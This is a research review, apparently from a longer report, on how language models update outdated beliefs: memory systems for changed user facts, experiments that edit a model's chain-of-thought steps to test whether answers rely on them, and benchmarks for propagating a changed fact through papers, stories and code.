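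Premise resistance has the lowest scores, but this question gives the model a reason to accept the old belief. The question comes after the news about the leg, so "rides a bike every day" could be read to mean that the leg has healed. That reading might justify writing the maintenance plan, but it doesn't explain why the answers didn't mention the injury, and the grader accepted any answer that acknowledged the new state.

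### Why the old memory comes back

Most memory frameworks search by similarity of meaning. They convert the question and each note into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then return the notes whose lists are closest to the question's. A question about commuting is close to a note about cycling to work and much further from one about basketball and a broken leg. This closeness doesn't indicate whether a note is still true.

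This effect was strong in LightMem. When the direct question mentioned the old belief, LightMem ranked the old memory first 88.2% of the time and the new one first 5.2% of the time. When the user asked for help without mentioning either the old or the new belief, it ranked the old memory first 25.5% of the time.

But better retrieval wouldn't be enough. The new memory was among the 20 that LightMem retrieved for 67.8% of the requests for help, and the answer was still wrong in 78.6% of those cases. LightMem could also have resolved the conflict earlier, when it stored the new message. Its search for related entries found the old one 60.5% of the time, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

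Models without a memory framework also did badly, even though both messages were in the prompt. Chao and colleagues measured attention in two Qwen3.5 models. The final question attended more to the old and new conversations than to neighbouring ones, but the new conversation barely attended to the old one. The models apparently didn't reconcile the two as they read, so they had to do it when someone asked a question. When they answered requests for help correctly, they tended to attend relatively more to the new conversation. The samples were small (up to 20 scenarios per group), and attention alone doesn't establish what caused an answer.

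### Revising memories when news arrives

CUPMEM does this work as soon as a new conversation comes in. It files what it knows about the user in labelled slots, such as "current commute mode", which it groups into ten domains. The process has four steps:

1. A language model extracts any changes in the user's situation. The broken leg goes under health and mobility.
2. The program looks for older memories that the change might affect. It searches the domain that the news directly concerns, other domains that a language model expects it to affect (here, routine and transport), and a limited number of entries from everywhere else.
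3. A language model decides whether to keep each of these memories, archive it as out of date, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown.
4. When a question arrives, the program checks what it presupposes against these labels and treats only the active memories as current.

If the assistant can mark a value as unknown, it can drop a belief without replacing it (contraction) as well as update it to a new value (revision). The broken leg is a reason to stop assuming that the user cycles, but the assistant can't tell from it whether they now take the bus.

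CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Most of the gain came from the first two kinds of question. The fourth step does almost exactly what premise resistance measures, and the same team designed both. However, the team fixed the slots before the evaluation and didn't base them on the benchmark's list of attributes. On requests for help, CUPMEM scored only 32% and 43%, so correct labels in the memory often did not lead to a suitable plan. It cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

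A stronger model seems to help with that last step. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang et al., 2026) adapted the Type II scenarios so that an AI agent leaves a team and returns after things have changed. On 60 of these scenarios, CUPMEM with a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 80.6% overall and 75.0% on requests for help, using about 2 million tokens per scenario. Three simpler methods used about a ninth as many tokens and scored no more than 33.3%. The TRACE method, which checks saved memories only when the agent returns, scored 58.9% with a quarter of CUPMEM's tokens.

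CUPMEM's second step addresses a weakness in an earlier method, ERASE. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ERASE for collections of facts that change as new documents arrive. When a document reports that Charles has become king, ERASE retrieves the stored facts most similar to the document. A language model then decides whether the document supports each fact, leaves it unaffected or makes it false. The model rewrites false facts where possible, so "Queen Elizabeth II is head of state of Scotland" becomes a statement about King Charles III.

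This worked for changes that the text stated directly. In a test with invented conversations, ERASE raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on facts that had changed once from 57.8%, with ordinary retrieval, to 65.3%. Other changes had to be inferred. If Bob leaves Microsoft for Google, for example, Jane at Microsoft is no longer his co-worker, even if nobody mentions her. On these changes, ERASE scored 26.5%, while a version that stored facts without editing them scored 26.4%. Li and colleagues found that the search often missed the facts that needed editing. ERASE chooses what to revise by similarity, so it can miss a dependent fact that doesn't resemble the new information, just as a search about commuting can miss a broken leg.

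Adding new text to ERASE's collection took about 42,000 tokens with another model, Mixtral, and each question then took 1,700. Putting the whole conversation in the prompt took 7,300 tokens per question, so ERASE uses fewer tokens overall after about eight questions per addition. It was also less accurate on inferred facts that had changed once, at 20.1% compared with 43.2% for the whole conversation.

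Stating the dependency outright doesn't solve the problem either. In *MEME* (2026), the user gives the assistant rules, such as switching to a particular medicine if their condition changes to high blood pressure. The condition then changes, and the assistant must say which medicine the user takes. Six memory systems running on GPT-4.1 mini averaged 3% on such questions. When there was no rule for the new value and the right answer was "uncertain", they averaged 2%. In one example traced through all six systems, four failed to retrieve the change, and the other two retrieved it but still gave the old value.

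The best result came when Claude Opus 4.7 kept the notes in a plain text file. It recorded what each fact depended on, and when something changed, it looked for the dependent entries and rewrote them. In a test on 20 histories, this raised the two scores to 32% and 60%, at about 23 times the cost of using GPT-4.1 mini. But the score for recalling how a fact had changed over time fell from 70% to 20%.

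### Checking the answer instead

In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) check the assistant's answer before the user sees it. One way is to list what a draft assumes about the user and look for anything out of date. GPT-5.5 found the outdated assumption in 88% of drafts answering direct questions, but in only 38% of those answering requests for help. A list of weekend activities in Seattle, for example, can assume that the user lives there without stating it, so there is no statement to check.

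Their program, StateAuditor, also works in the other direction. It searches the memory for changes, such as a move from Seattle to Austin, and checks whether the draft fits the current value. If not, it has the draft rewritten. Across all 400 STALE scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 39.5% when it answered from retrieved parts of the history and 73.6% with these checks. Its score on requests for help rose from 63.5% to 80.5% for Type I and from 49.0% to 75.5% for Type II.

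### What a scorpion in a boot proves

All these scores depend on whether the old belief should change, and in some scenarios it only probably should. In one of the Type II examples, a user says they have got used to the pace of life in Portland. Later, they mention finding a bark scorpion in their boot and say relentless dry heat drove it indoors. According to the benchmark, the user no longer lives in Portland.

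Bark scorpions live in the deserts of the American south-west, so the user is probably not in Portland that day, but they could be visiting the desert. Suppose that, before the message, there was a 2% chance that they had moved there and a 4% chance that they were visiting. If a scorpion is equally likely in either case and impossible in Portland, the message raises the chance that they have moved to one in three. That is a good reason to ask where they live, but it is far from the entailment that the definition requires.

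In other Type II scenarios, it is much closer to certain that the life change makes the memory out of date. For example, one user keeps two evenings a week free for friends, then starts working night shifts and has only one evening free.

Chao and colleagues built the benchmark in a way that encouraged obscure clues. For Type II, they told the language model that it was a mystery novelist who hides clues in casual dialogue. The automatic check then required only a "plausible common-sense dependency", which is a weaker standard than entailment. Human reviewers rejected conflicts based on "loose logical association", but the scorpion example stayed in the benchmark. The automatic grader agreed with people on 95.8% of answers, but that figure measures how well it applied the answer key, which treats every conflict as real.

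A model passes the direct question if it recognises that the old belief may no longer be valid, but fails if it says it doesn't know. When the user asks for help, the model's plan has to fit the new state, and the grader fails answers that are too vague. A model that asked whether the user still lives in Portland could therefore fail, even though this may be the best reply. Uncertain scenarios may account for part of the gap between Type I and Type II.

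STALE also can't detect over-retraction, because every scenario contains a conflict. A system that marked every memory as out of date would pass all the direct questions. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes memories that should survive. Its program, StateGraph, records which memories depend on which, as a truth maintenance system does, but has to infer the links from conversation. For each possible link, it uses a language model to judge whether one memory would still hold if the other failed and everything else stayed the same. When a memory fails, StateGraph withdraws any memory that strictly depends on it and has no other support, and marks those that depend on it more weakly as uncertain.

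StateGraph wrongly invalidated memories at a rate of 5.2%, compared with 10.6% for a reimplementation of CUPMEM. It also missed fewer memories that should have changed (10.8% against 29.6%). Without the check for other support, its rate of wrong invalidations rose to 21.0%. The test has only 50 cases, all written by the researchers, who didn't record how many times they ran each system.

Sun and He measured the same kind of error on 237 cases without a conflict. StateAuditor wrongly corrected only 7 of the answers. But it also added questions to check that old information was still true, and the corrections and questions together changed about 80% of the conflict-free answers. Depending on which model judged them, 56% to 94% of the added questions were unnecessary. A version that made corrections but asked no questions rewrote only 3% of the conflict-free answers, and it scored 72.3% on STALE,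 only slightly below the full version's 73.6%.

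## Changing a step in the model's own reasoning

Because a model's chain of thought becomes part of its input, a researcher can stop the model partway through a calculation, change one number, and let it continue. If the later steps use the new number, the model is relying on the written reasoning. If they don't, the answer must come from somewhere else, such as the original problem or a memorised solution.

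People also edit or read a model's reasoning for practical purposes. A teacher who corrects one line of a model's grading rubric expects the grade to change. Others read chains of thought to check that an AI system isn't planning something unsafe, which only works if the text is related to what the system does next.

### Repairing an error or keeping an old answer

Suppose four friends each buy a £20 ticket, share a £16 taxi and split the cost equally. A model calculates that the tickets cost 4 × 20 = 80, the total is 80 + 16 = 96, and each friend pays 96 ÷ 4 = 24. An experimenter stops the model after the first step and changes 80 to 100.

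| Continuation | What the model writes next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the edit | 100 + 16 = 116, and 116 ÷ 4 = 29 | £29 |
| Keeps the old answer | 100 + 16 = 116, and 116 ÷ 4 = 24 | £24 |
| Repairs the edit | Wait, 4 × 20 is 80. So 80 + 16 = 96, and 96 ÷ 4 = 24 | £24 |

The problem still says that four people bought £20 tickets, so 80 is right and 100 is a mistake. A model that restores 80 does what a careful person would, and its answer isn't outdated, because the problem hasn't changed. A model that writes £116 and then £24 seems to have made a local patch, but £24 is still the right answer, even though the written steps no longer support it.

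To test updating, the experimenter has to change the facts of the problem as well as the model's working. They could delete the ticket price and state that the tickets cost £100 in total, or tell the model that someone has corrected the line and that the correction takes precedence. The right answer is then £29, and £24 is outdated. Without such a change, editing a step can still show whether the model uses it, provided the experimenter can calculate the answer the new value would produce, but a model that ignores the edit may be right to do so.

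In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found all these kinds of continuation in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from 2025. They had the model add three-digit numbers in steps, altered a number in its working, and let it finish. Two people classified 60 of the continuations. In 44, the model explicitly corrected the error, and in 2 it carried the error through to a wrong sum. In 8, it reasoned with the error but gave the right sum.

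In the other 6, the model added a step that cancelled the error out. One problem was 252 + 175, and the edit made the model start by adding 500 instead of 100. The model then subtracted 325, which gives the right answer of 427. That subtraction makes little sense unless the model already had some information about the answer.

### Following a wrong step to the end

The final answer was right in 58 of those 60 cases, so it reveals little about how the model got there. This is a problem for an influential early test from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them or paraphrased them, and checked whether the final answer changed. On many tasks, larger models changed their answers less, which suggested that they relied less on their written reasoning.

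Kang and colleagues object that a model can reach the original answer by finding and correcting the mistake, which is a way of using the reasoning. In 2024, Bentham and colleagues found that a measure of this kind closely tracked accuracy, so it may partly reflect how capable a model is.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) uses a task in which every step has exactly one right value. Four letters start in four boxes, and the model writes out the whole arrangement after each of up to 24 swaps. Xin replaced one arrangement with a different one and calculated the arrangement that the remaining swaps would then produce. With 24 possible arrangements, a model is unlikely to match that result by luck.

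Larger models followed the edit to the predicted result more often. In Qwen3, the rate rose from 16% in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, to 97% in the 14-billion-weight model. After the further training that turns the models into assistants, the rates were 18% and 100%. The rate also rose with size in Gemma 3, from 27% to 98%, and in Llama 3, from 7% to 73%. No model returned to the right arrangement more than 6% of the time.

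Larger models can therefore carry a changed value through a long series of written steps. In this task, they had no other way to get the answer. Without writing the steps, even the capable models did no better than guessing on problems with four or more swaps.

The prompt still listed the original arrangement and all the swaps, so a model that followed the edit got the problem wrong. The larger models rarely made mistakes of their own, but they almost never corrected the inserted error, even though they could have found it by comparing the edited step with the line above.

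GPT-OSS-20B corrected most of its errors, and the difference may come from the test setup. Xin turned off extended reasoning and gave the models three worked examples in a strict format, which left them little room to revise. GPT-OSS-20B can also probably add three-digit numbers without writing out the steps, so it can compare the altered number with its own sum.

### Rubrics, checklists and program traces

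Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns a structured piece of reasoning into an answer, so that every edit has a definite result. The model had to produce one of four structures before answering:

- a rubric for grading a chemistry answer, in which the grade is the number of items marked true
- a list of yes-or-no questions for deciding whether a claim is supported
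- a query for checking a statement against a table
- a trace of the values of a program's variables, for predicting its output

One of their examples of a trace uses this program:

```
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

For x = 3, the trace gives y as 4, and the program returns 8. If the experimenter changes that 4 to 7, the new answer is 14.

The researchers tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 and turned off extended reasoning in those that offered it. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the structure in the prompt, first with the model's own structure and then with the edited one.

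| Model | Rubric | Question list | Table query | Program trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 63 → 71 | 72 → 41 | 28 → 49 | 55 → 35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 85 → 86 | 85 → 60 | 57 → 71 | 66 → 27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 83 → 83 | 45 → 12 | 66 → 77 | 74 → 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 → 77 | 81 → 74 | 47 → 64 | 60 → 47 |
| Average of all 12 | 63 → 58 | 70 → 55 | 29 → 48 | 46 → 30 |

The larger models followed edited rubrics about as well as their own, but not edited program traces, where the largest model fell from 74% to 17%. Somov and colleagues suggest that models good at coding calculate the output directly from the program. If so, these models are not making a mistake, because the program does return 8 for x = 3, regardless of the trace. There is more reason for an edited rubric to change the answer, because the instructions define the grade as the number of true items. The question-list instructions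 tell the model to base its verdict on the answers but don't give a rule for combining them.

Somov and colleagues also told two 8-billion-parameter models that someone might have altered the structure and that the structure took precedence over everything else. The strongest version of this instruction called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". With program traces, Qwen3 8B's answers matched both its own structure and the edited one in 30% of cases, with or without the instruction. The instruction raised its score on rubrics from 52% to 63% but lowered it on question lists from 31% to 21%. Llama 3.1 8B improved on question lists and got worse on rubrics. Failures under this instruction are better evidence of a problem with updating, because the original input no longer justifies an answer that conflicts with the edited structure.

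Training helped more than instructions in some tasks. The researchers trained the models on pairs of answers to prefer the one that followed the edit. This raised Qwen3 8B's score to 73% on rubrics and 37% on traces, but left it at 29% on question lists.

Somov and colleagues' main result is the gap between how often a model's answer matches its own structure and how often it matches both that structure and the edited one. This gap can never be negative, and ordinary errors widen it. If a model matched each structure 80% of the time and its errors were independent, it would match both 64% of the time, leaving a gap of 16 points even though it followed edits as readily as its own work. On three of the four tasks, the average gap was about 18 to 23 points.

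Models also followed edits that spoiled a correct structure more often than edits that repaired a wrong one. The repairs all involved cases that the model had got wrong, which were probably harder to begin with, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

The gap almost disappeared when the model passed the structure to a program that applied the rule, falling below 3 points in most cases. This solves the problem for a teacher who wants the grade to reflect a corrected rubric. But it is weaker evidence about the model's reasoning, because the model only has to copy the edited structure into the request and the program recalculates the answer.

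### Edits that leave the text unchanged

When a model follows a visible edit to its reasoning, it may be reacting to the altered text even if it doesn't normally rely on that step. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tried to avoid this problem by changing the model's hidden states while leaving the text unchanged.

Each problem consists of facts about invented words and a question that takes two to six lookups to answer. For each step, the researchers changed one fact so that the lookup gave a different word, and calculated the new final answer. They ran the model on the altered problem, saved its hidden states from when it wrote that step, and inserted them at the same step of the original run. The text still contained the old word, but the inserted hidden states carried information about the new one.

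In Qwen3 4B, this changed the final answer to the predicted one 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane inserted the states at a random place, so most of the written steps were contributing to the answer. Editing the word in the text produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time, and they conclude that text edits exaggerate how much a model relies on its reasoning.

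Inserting hidden states may also be a less complete edit than changing the text. In another test, the researchers inserted states at the original fact in the prompt and had the model rewrite all its reasoning, which should set an upper limit on what the method can achieve. This changed the answer 83% of the time, still less often than the text edit. The inserted states covered only one layer at a time, and the method cut them short when the two words had different lengths. Some of the difference between 76.9% and 88.2% may therefore come from the method.

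The smaller Qwen3 1.7B relied on its reasoning steps less, especially in long problems. Inserting hidden states gave the predicted answer in 68.4% of problems with two lookups but 29.7% of those with six. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed between 75% and 79% at every length.

### Scoring only the runs that were right

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used only runs in which the model had answered correctly and in the right format before the edit. That left 224 of 250 runs for the larger model and 120 of 250 for the smaller one, so the comparison between them covers different sets of problems. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how much this kind of selection can matter.

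In one experiment, models solved arithmetic problems in which each step uses the results of earlier ones. One step was then replaced with a new value, as in "S3 = 12 (given)", and a program calculated the new answer. This edit changes the problem itself, so the old value no longer follows from it, which makes the test fairer than changing only a line of working. However, the model sees the edited problem in a fresh prompt, without its earlier reasoning, so it has no old answer to keep.

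These are the results for GLM-5.3, a 2026 model, on 1,000 problems:

| | Edited problem right | Edited problem wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem right | 299 | 216 |
| Original problem wrong | 208 | 277 |

Across all the problems, the model got 507 of 1,000 edited versions right, or 50.7%. A researcher who kept only the 515 problems that it had originally solved would report 299 out of 515, or 58.1%. In general, the difference is

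Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where C is 1 if the model solves the original problem and 0 if it doesn't, and A does the same for the edited one. The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive when the two successes tend to go together. In this case it is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515, or about 0.038, and dividing by 0.515 gives the difference of 7.4 percentage points.

The difference was positive for all four models that made mistakes on the original problems, though for two of them it was small enough to be due to chance. Part of the difference arises because short problems are easier, so a model is more likely to solve both versions. For GLM-5.3, the number of steps available for editing accounted for 43% of the difference.

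Selecting which cases to count can change the results much more for weak models. In Xin's box task, the assistant version of the smallest Qwen3 model followed 18% of edits overall, but 44% when it had tracked the boxes correctly up to that point. Either figure can be useful, since a model that has already lost track of the boxes can hardly keep track of a new arrangement. But they measure different things, so a researcher who reports only one should say which.

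GLM-5.3 solved 51.5% of the original problems and 50.7% of the edited ones, so its results don't show that it had trouble updating, and its mistakes may be ordinary arithmetic errors. Two other models did worse on the edited problems. Qwen3.8-max went from solving all 20 of its problems to solving 12, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite went from all 17 to 9. These samples are tiny, and the wording of the edit could have confused the models. Pan and Pan designed a harmless edit that leaves the answer unchanged, which could have separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the new value, but they used it only to check the problems and give no results from it for individual models.

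### Answers available before the reasoning

A model may ignore an edited step because it already had an answer before it wrote any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for these early answers in five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about a soldier using an iPhone at Iwo Jima contains an anachronism.

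For each model and kind of question, the researchers took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. In one test, they replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis, and in another, they had GPT-5 edit it slightly so that it implied the opposite answer. They also trained a probe to predict the final answer from the model's hidden state just before it began to reason. A probe score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range across the five models.

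| Questions | Answers changed, reasoning removed (%) | Answers changed, wrong reasoning substituted (%) | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14 | 52–78 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Logical deduction | 0–20 | 18–40 | 0.69–0.88 |
| Social behaviour | 0–2 | 10–38 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Sports | 10–52 | 16–54 | 0.81–0.96 |

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question type. Replacing the reasoning with wrong reasoning changed more answers than removing it in 19 of the 20. On anachronisms, the models hardly needed their reasoning, yet wrong reasoning changed more than half of every model's correct answers, so an answer available before the reasoning can still be changed by it.

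The removal test is limited evidence that the model chose its answer early, because the model could still work out the answer after the ellipsis, while completing the sentence "So the best answer is". Qwen2.5 3B never changed its answer to a logic question when its reasoning was removed, even though the probe could predict those answers only weakly (0.69). The test also included only questions the model had got right, which were probably easier.

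Cox and colleagues also shifted the models' hidden states in the direction that the probe associated with the opposite answer. This changed answers more often than equally large shifts in other directions. Some models then generated false premises that supported the new answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a false statement about him seem plausible. Others generated true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them. However, the researchers applied the shift to every token, including the answer, so it may have affected the answer directly as well as through the reasoning.

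Reasoning models may depend more on what they write. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, the probe did much worse on everything except anachronisms, and shifting the hidden states had almost no effect on the answers.

Two models can also be equally good at a task but use their reasoning very differently. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one step at a time, deleted the steps after it, and measured how much more confident the model was in the right answer than in the alternatives. On a set of logic problems, this gap shrank by 84% on average for Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma 2 9B, which got 99% of the problems right, it grew by about half. The reasoning seems to have distracted Gemma from an answer it could reach on its own. Because the study measured only confidence in the original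 answer, it doesn't show whether a corrupted step would lead a model to a particular new answer.

### When the edit changes how the model works

All these experiments rely on a model treating an edited step as it would have treated the original. Kang and colleagues found that models don't always do so. In their addition problems, each intermediate sum appears twice, once as the result of one step and once at the start of the next, as in "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed one or both copies of 511 and recorded how often the next sum changed to match.

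| Number changed | Next sum matches the edit |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

When only one copy of the sum was changed, the model usually still wrote 541, but when both were changed, it used the new number every time. A single changed copy contradicts the other, and the model apparently treats it as an error and gets the sum from elsewhere, probably from the original numbers. The final answer followed the same pattern. Changing only the last copy of the sum in the reasoning had no effect, but changing the last two gave the new answer 99.2% of the time.

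To see what the model does differently after an edit, Kang and colleagues recorded its attention patterns on 20 other problems without edits, then forced it to use those patterns while it processed an edited step. With only the second 511 changed, the next sum matched the edit 73.3% of the time instead of 21.1%. The match rate was only 14.7% with patterns from edited problems, so the increase didn't come from fixing the attention in place alone.

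In an unedited run, the model probably does calculate 541 from the written 511. The edit makes it shift its attention elsewhere, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that it never used the number. Kang and colleagues found that this effect was weaker at most of the other steps they tested. Across the steps in their first experiment, changing one input produced the matching result 39.3% of the time on average. The probabilities the model gave to different answers suggest that a single step often involves both a calculation from the written numbers and a separate route to the right sum. They therefore describe the reasoning as partly calculation and partly justification.

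A model can react to an edit in this way without being able to report it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the chains of thought in their tests and asked four open reasoning models which ones had changed. The models did only slightly better than guessing, even though the instructions warned them about possible changes. On two of the three sets of questions, most results were no better than chance even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. The models were also no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than changes to another model's.

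Most of these edits removed, reworded or replaced reasoning without introducing an obvious error, so they gave the models less to notice than a line like "112 + 100 = 812". The models were better at locating an added step unrelated to the problem, which they did 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. Napa and colleagues expect the strongest commercial models to be better at detecting changes, but could not test those models because their developers don't let outsiders write part of the chain of thought.

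## Changing a fact in a manuscript, a story or a codebase

A model that edits a long text has to find the conclusions that depend on a changed fact as well as revise them, because nobody asks about them one at a time. Suppose a research team cuts its dataset from 215 documents to 80 and asks a model to update the paper. The model changes every 215 to 80, but the paper still says the experiments covered "a few hundred items". *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tested how often models miss such sentences.

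A similar oversight in a codebase, the files that make up a program, can stop the program from running. Programmers can catch many of these mistakes with searches, compilers and tests, but most of these tools don't work on prose.

### From 215 documents to 80

To score an edit, Kruthof had to know every sentence it affected. Each manuscript therefore began as a fact graph, a record of which facts imply others and which sentences express each fact. In the example, the number of documents implies that the dataset is "medium-scale", and sentences throughout the paper depend on one fact or the other. A program wrote a stiffly worded manuscript from the graph, and GPT-5 mini reworded each sentence. This produced 122 editing tasks based on 89 invented papers, with about 16 dependent sentences per task.

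The three main scores match the measures in the concert table. Local edit success covers the edited fact, edit-ripple adherence is the propagation rate, and the collateral damage rate covers unrelated sentences.

Dependent sentences come in four kinds. The last two columns give the percentage of each kind that Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five systems, revised correctly when it rewrote the paper directly and when it wrote a short plan first.

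| Kind of sentence | Example | Sentences | Direct | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the number | "across 215 paper-like documents" | 1,239 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Uses the standard label | "a medium-scale evaluation suite" | 226 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| Implicit (a paraphrase from a fixed list) | "of intermediate scope" | 168 | 72.6 | 60.1 |
| Free-form (any other wording) | "neither tiny nor sprawling" | 274 | 70.1 | 51.5 |

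Nearly two-thirds of the dependent sentences repeat the number, so an overall average hides the problem, as it did in RippleEdits. Claude revised 93% of all the dependent sentences correctly, and on a second version of the test, a find-and-replace program scored 75%. Kruthof's main result therefore covers only the implicit and free-form sentences, plus a few equally difficult sentences that the edit should remove. On these, the five systems scored between 0.148 and 0.705.

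Planning first lowered Claude's score from 0.705 to 0.555. With a plan, Claude failed on 106 implicit and free-form sentences that it had revised correctly without one, and it correctly revised 34 that it had missed. GPT-5 mini also lost many of its correct revisions. The plan may have left out some sentences, made the model too cautious about the rest, or taken up too much of the prompt. Kruthof's data can't distinguish between these explanations. Writing a brief reason first usually helped models after a withdrawal, but there the reason had to support only one answer. A plan for a manuscript has to list every sentence that needs work, and a model may do worse with an incomplete list than with no list.

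Some of the sentences that Claude "missed" may not have needed revising. "A few hundred items" is wrong for 80 documents, but "neither tiny nor sprawling" could describe 80 as well as 215. The answer key lists the second phrase as outdated because the fact graph links it to "medium-scale". In a small pilot, Kruthof and an outside rater agreed closely on whether a revision had changed a sentence to fit the new fact, but they agreed no more than chance would predict on whether the sentence should have changed at all. Chance-level agreement can occur when both raters say yes to nearly everything, so they may not have disagreed often, but the result leaves the answer key unconfirmed.

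The scores also depend heavily on another model's judgement. An automatic check for the new value accepted only 30 of the 461 harder sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted another 295 as valid paraphrases. Together these give the 0.705. A judge from the same company might favour Claude, but the ranking held when a Llama model rescored some of the systems, and the Sonnet judge agreed well with the outside rater.

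To see whether real papers contain claims that depend on a number, such as calling a dataset of a given size "large-scale", Kruthof had GPT-5 mini search 199 papers from April 2026 that introduced datasets or benchmarks. It found such claims in 74. The problem can therefore arise in many real papers, but the audit doesn't measure how often a model would miss it there, and invented papers may be easier or harder to edit than real ones.

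### Stories that change too much

Researchers have given models a similar task with stories since *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019) introduced the TimeTravel dataset. Each story has five sentences. The second one changes, and the model has to adjust the last three to fit, changing as little as possible. If Pierre dresses up for Halloween as a werewolf instead of a vampire, for example, he needs a brown sweater instead of a black cape.

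Models at the time often replaced words without working out the consequences. In one story, Rob trips over another player during a football match and apologises. In the changed version, he takes up the guitar instead. A trained GPT model wrote that he "accidentally tripped over the guitar during the song" and that "the other person" was angry.

A model can score well on a task like this by copying the old ending, because a good rewrite shares most of its words. Girard and Piccardi (2026), in *DTO*, address this with a score that subtracts one similarity from another:

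Δ = M(output, new ending) − M(output, old ending)

M is any measure of how similar two texts are, and a person wrote the new ending. A model that copies the old ending gets a negative Δ. Girard and Piccardi trained a model directly on such scores, and it did better than a model with standard training. But several endings would fit the change, so a model could score lower just for writing a different one from the person's.

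Raghavan and colleagues avoid this problem in CoBe by listing, for each of 2,377 short scenarios, what should change and what should stay. Any rewrite that follows the list passes. They also check connecting words ("because" may have to become "despite"), the direction of changes in quantity, and unstated background conditions.

In one scenario, a professor notices that the sky is always clear when he plays classical music on the drive to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked to rewrite the story as if he had played music, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the sky clear. The music had coincided with clear skies but can't have caused them, so the rewrite should have kept the clouds.

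GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 53.9% of the time on average, not far above the 48.5% pass rate of the much smaller Gemma 27B. Models generally failed more often by changing something the edit didn't affect than by missing one of its consequences.

Another example is more open to dispute. A surgeon sees a fractured femur on a scan and schedules an operation. Asked to rewrite this as if he had recommended physiotherapy, Claude removed the fracture. Raghavan and colleagues count this as an error because a recommendation can't change what is on the scan. But a surgeon who recommends physiotherapy has probably not seen a fracture, so Claude's version is a reasonable backtracking answer. They imagine a user who needs the fracture to stay because the story is a case study for teaching staff to report bad decisions, but the request doesn't mention this purpose. Three wordings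 of the requests gave almost the same scores, though none told the model what to hold fixed.

### The same problem in code

When programmers change how one part of a program works, they also have to change the parts that rely on it. Suppose a travel program has a function called `last_train`, which always returns 23:00. A programmer changes it so that it needs to know the day. Three other places in the codebase still fit the old version:

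| Place | Does a search for "last_train" find it? | Does a compiler find it? | Does a test find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line that calls `last_train()` without a day | Yes | Yes, in many languages | Yes, if the test runs that line |
| A settings file that sends a reminder at 22:30 every day | No | No | Only if the test checks a Sunday |
| A help page saying that visitors can always get home after a 22:00 finish | No | No | No |

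A call site is a line that uses a function. A compiler translates code before it runs and rejects some inconsistencies. Python does little of this checking, so a bad call may fail only when the program reaches it. A test runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one.

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what the program does, and it often requires matching edits in many files. *RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that can search files, edit them and run commands, on RefactorBench, a set of 100 refactoring tasks in Python. Of 112 failures in 300 exploratory runs, 31 were partial completions in which the agent missed one or two files, and 26 involved a missing import or a reference that broke when code moved. The paper classes both groups, 50.9% of the failures, as correct local changes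 that didn't reach the dependent call sites. Another 26.8% came from errors in the refactored code's behaviour.

One task was to add an optional logging setting to a function in Django, a tool for building websites, and pass it in wherever other code called the function. The agent made only a local patch. It changed the function correctly but didn't search the rest of the codebase, so it missed two callers and two of the three tests failed. A single search for the function's name would probably have found the missed callers.

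Larger refactorings show the same pattern. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 170 refactorings from real projects in seven programming languages. The original developers changed an average of 11.5 files per refactoring, not counting tests. GPT-5.2 did best, completing 41.2% of the tasks with one set of tools and 21.8% with a more basic set.

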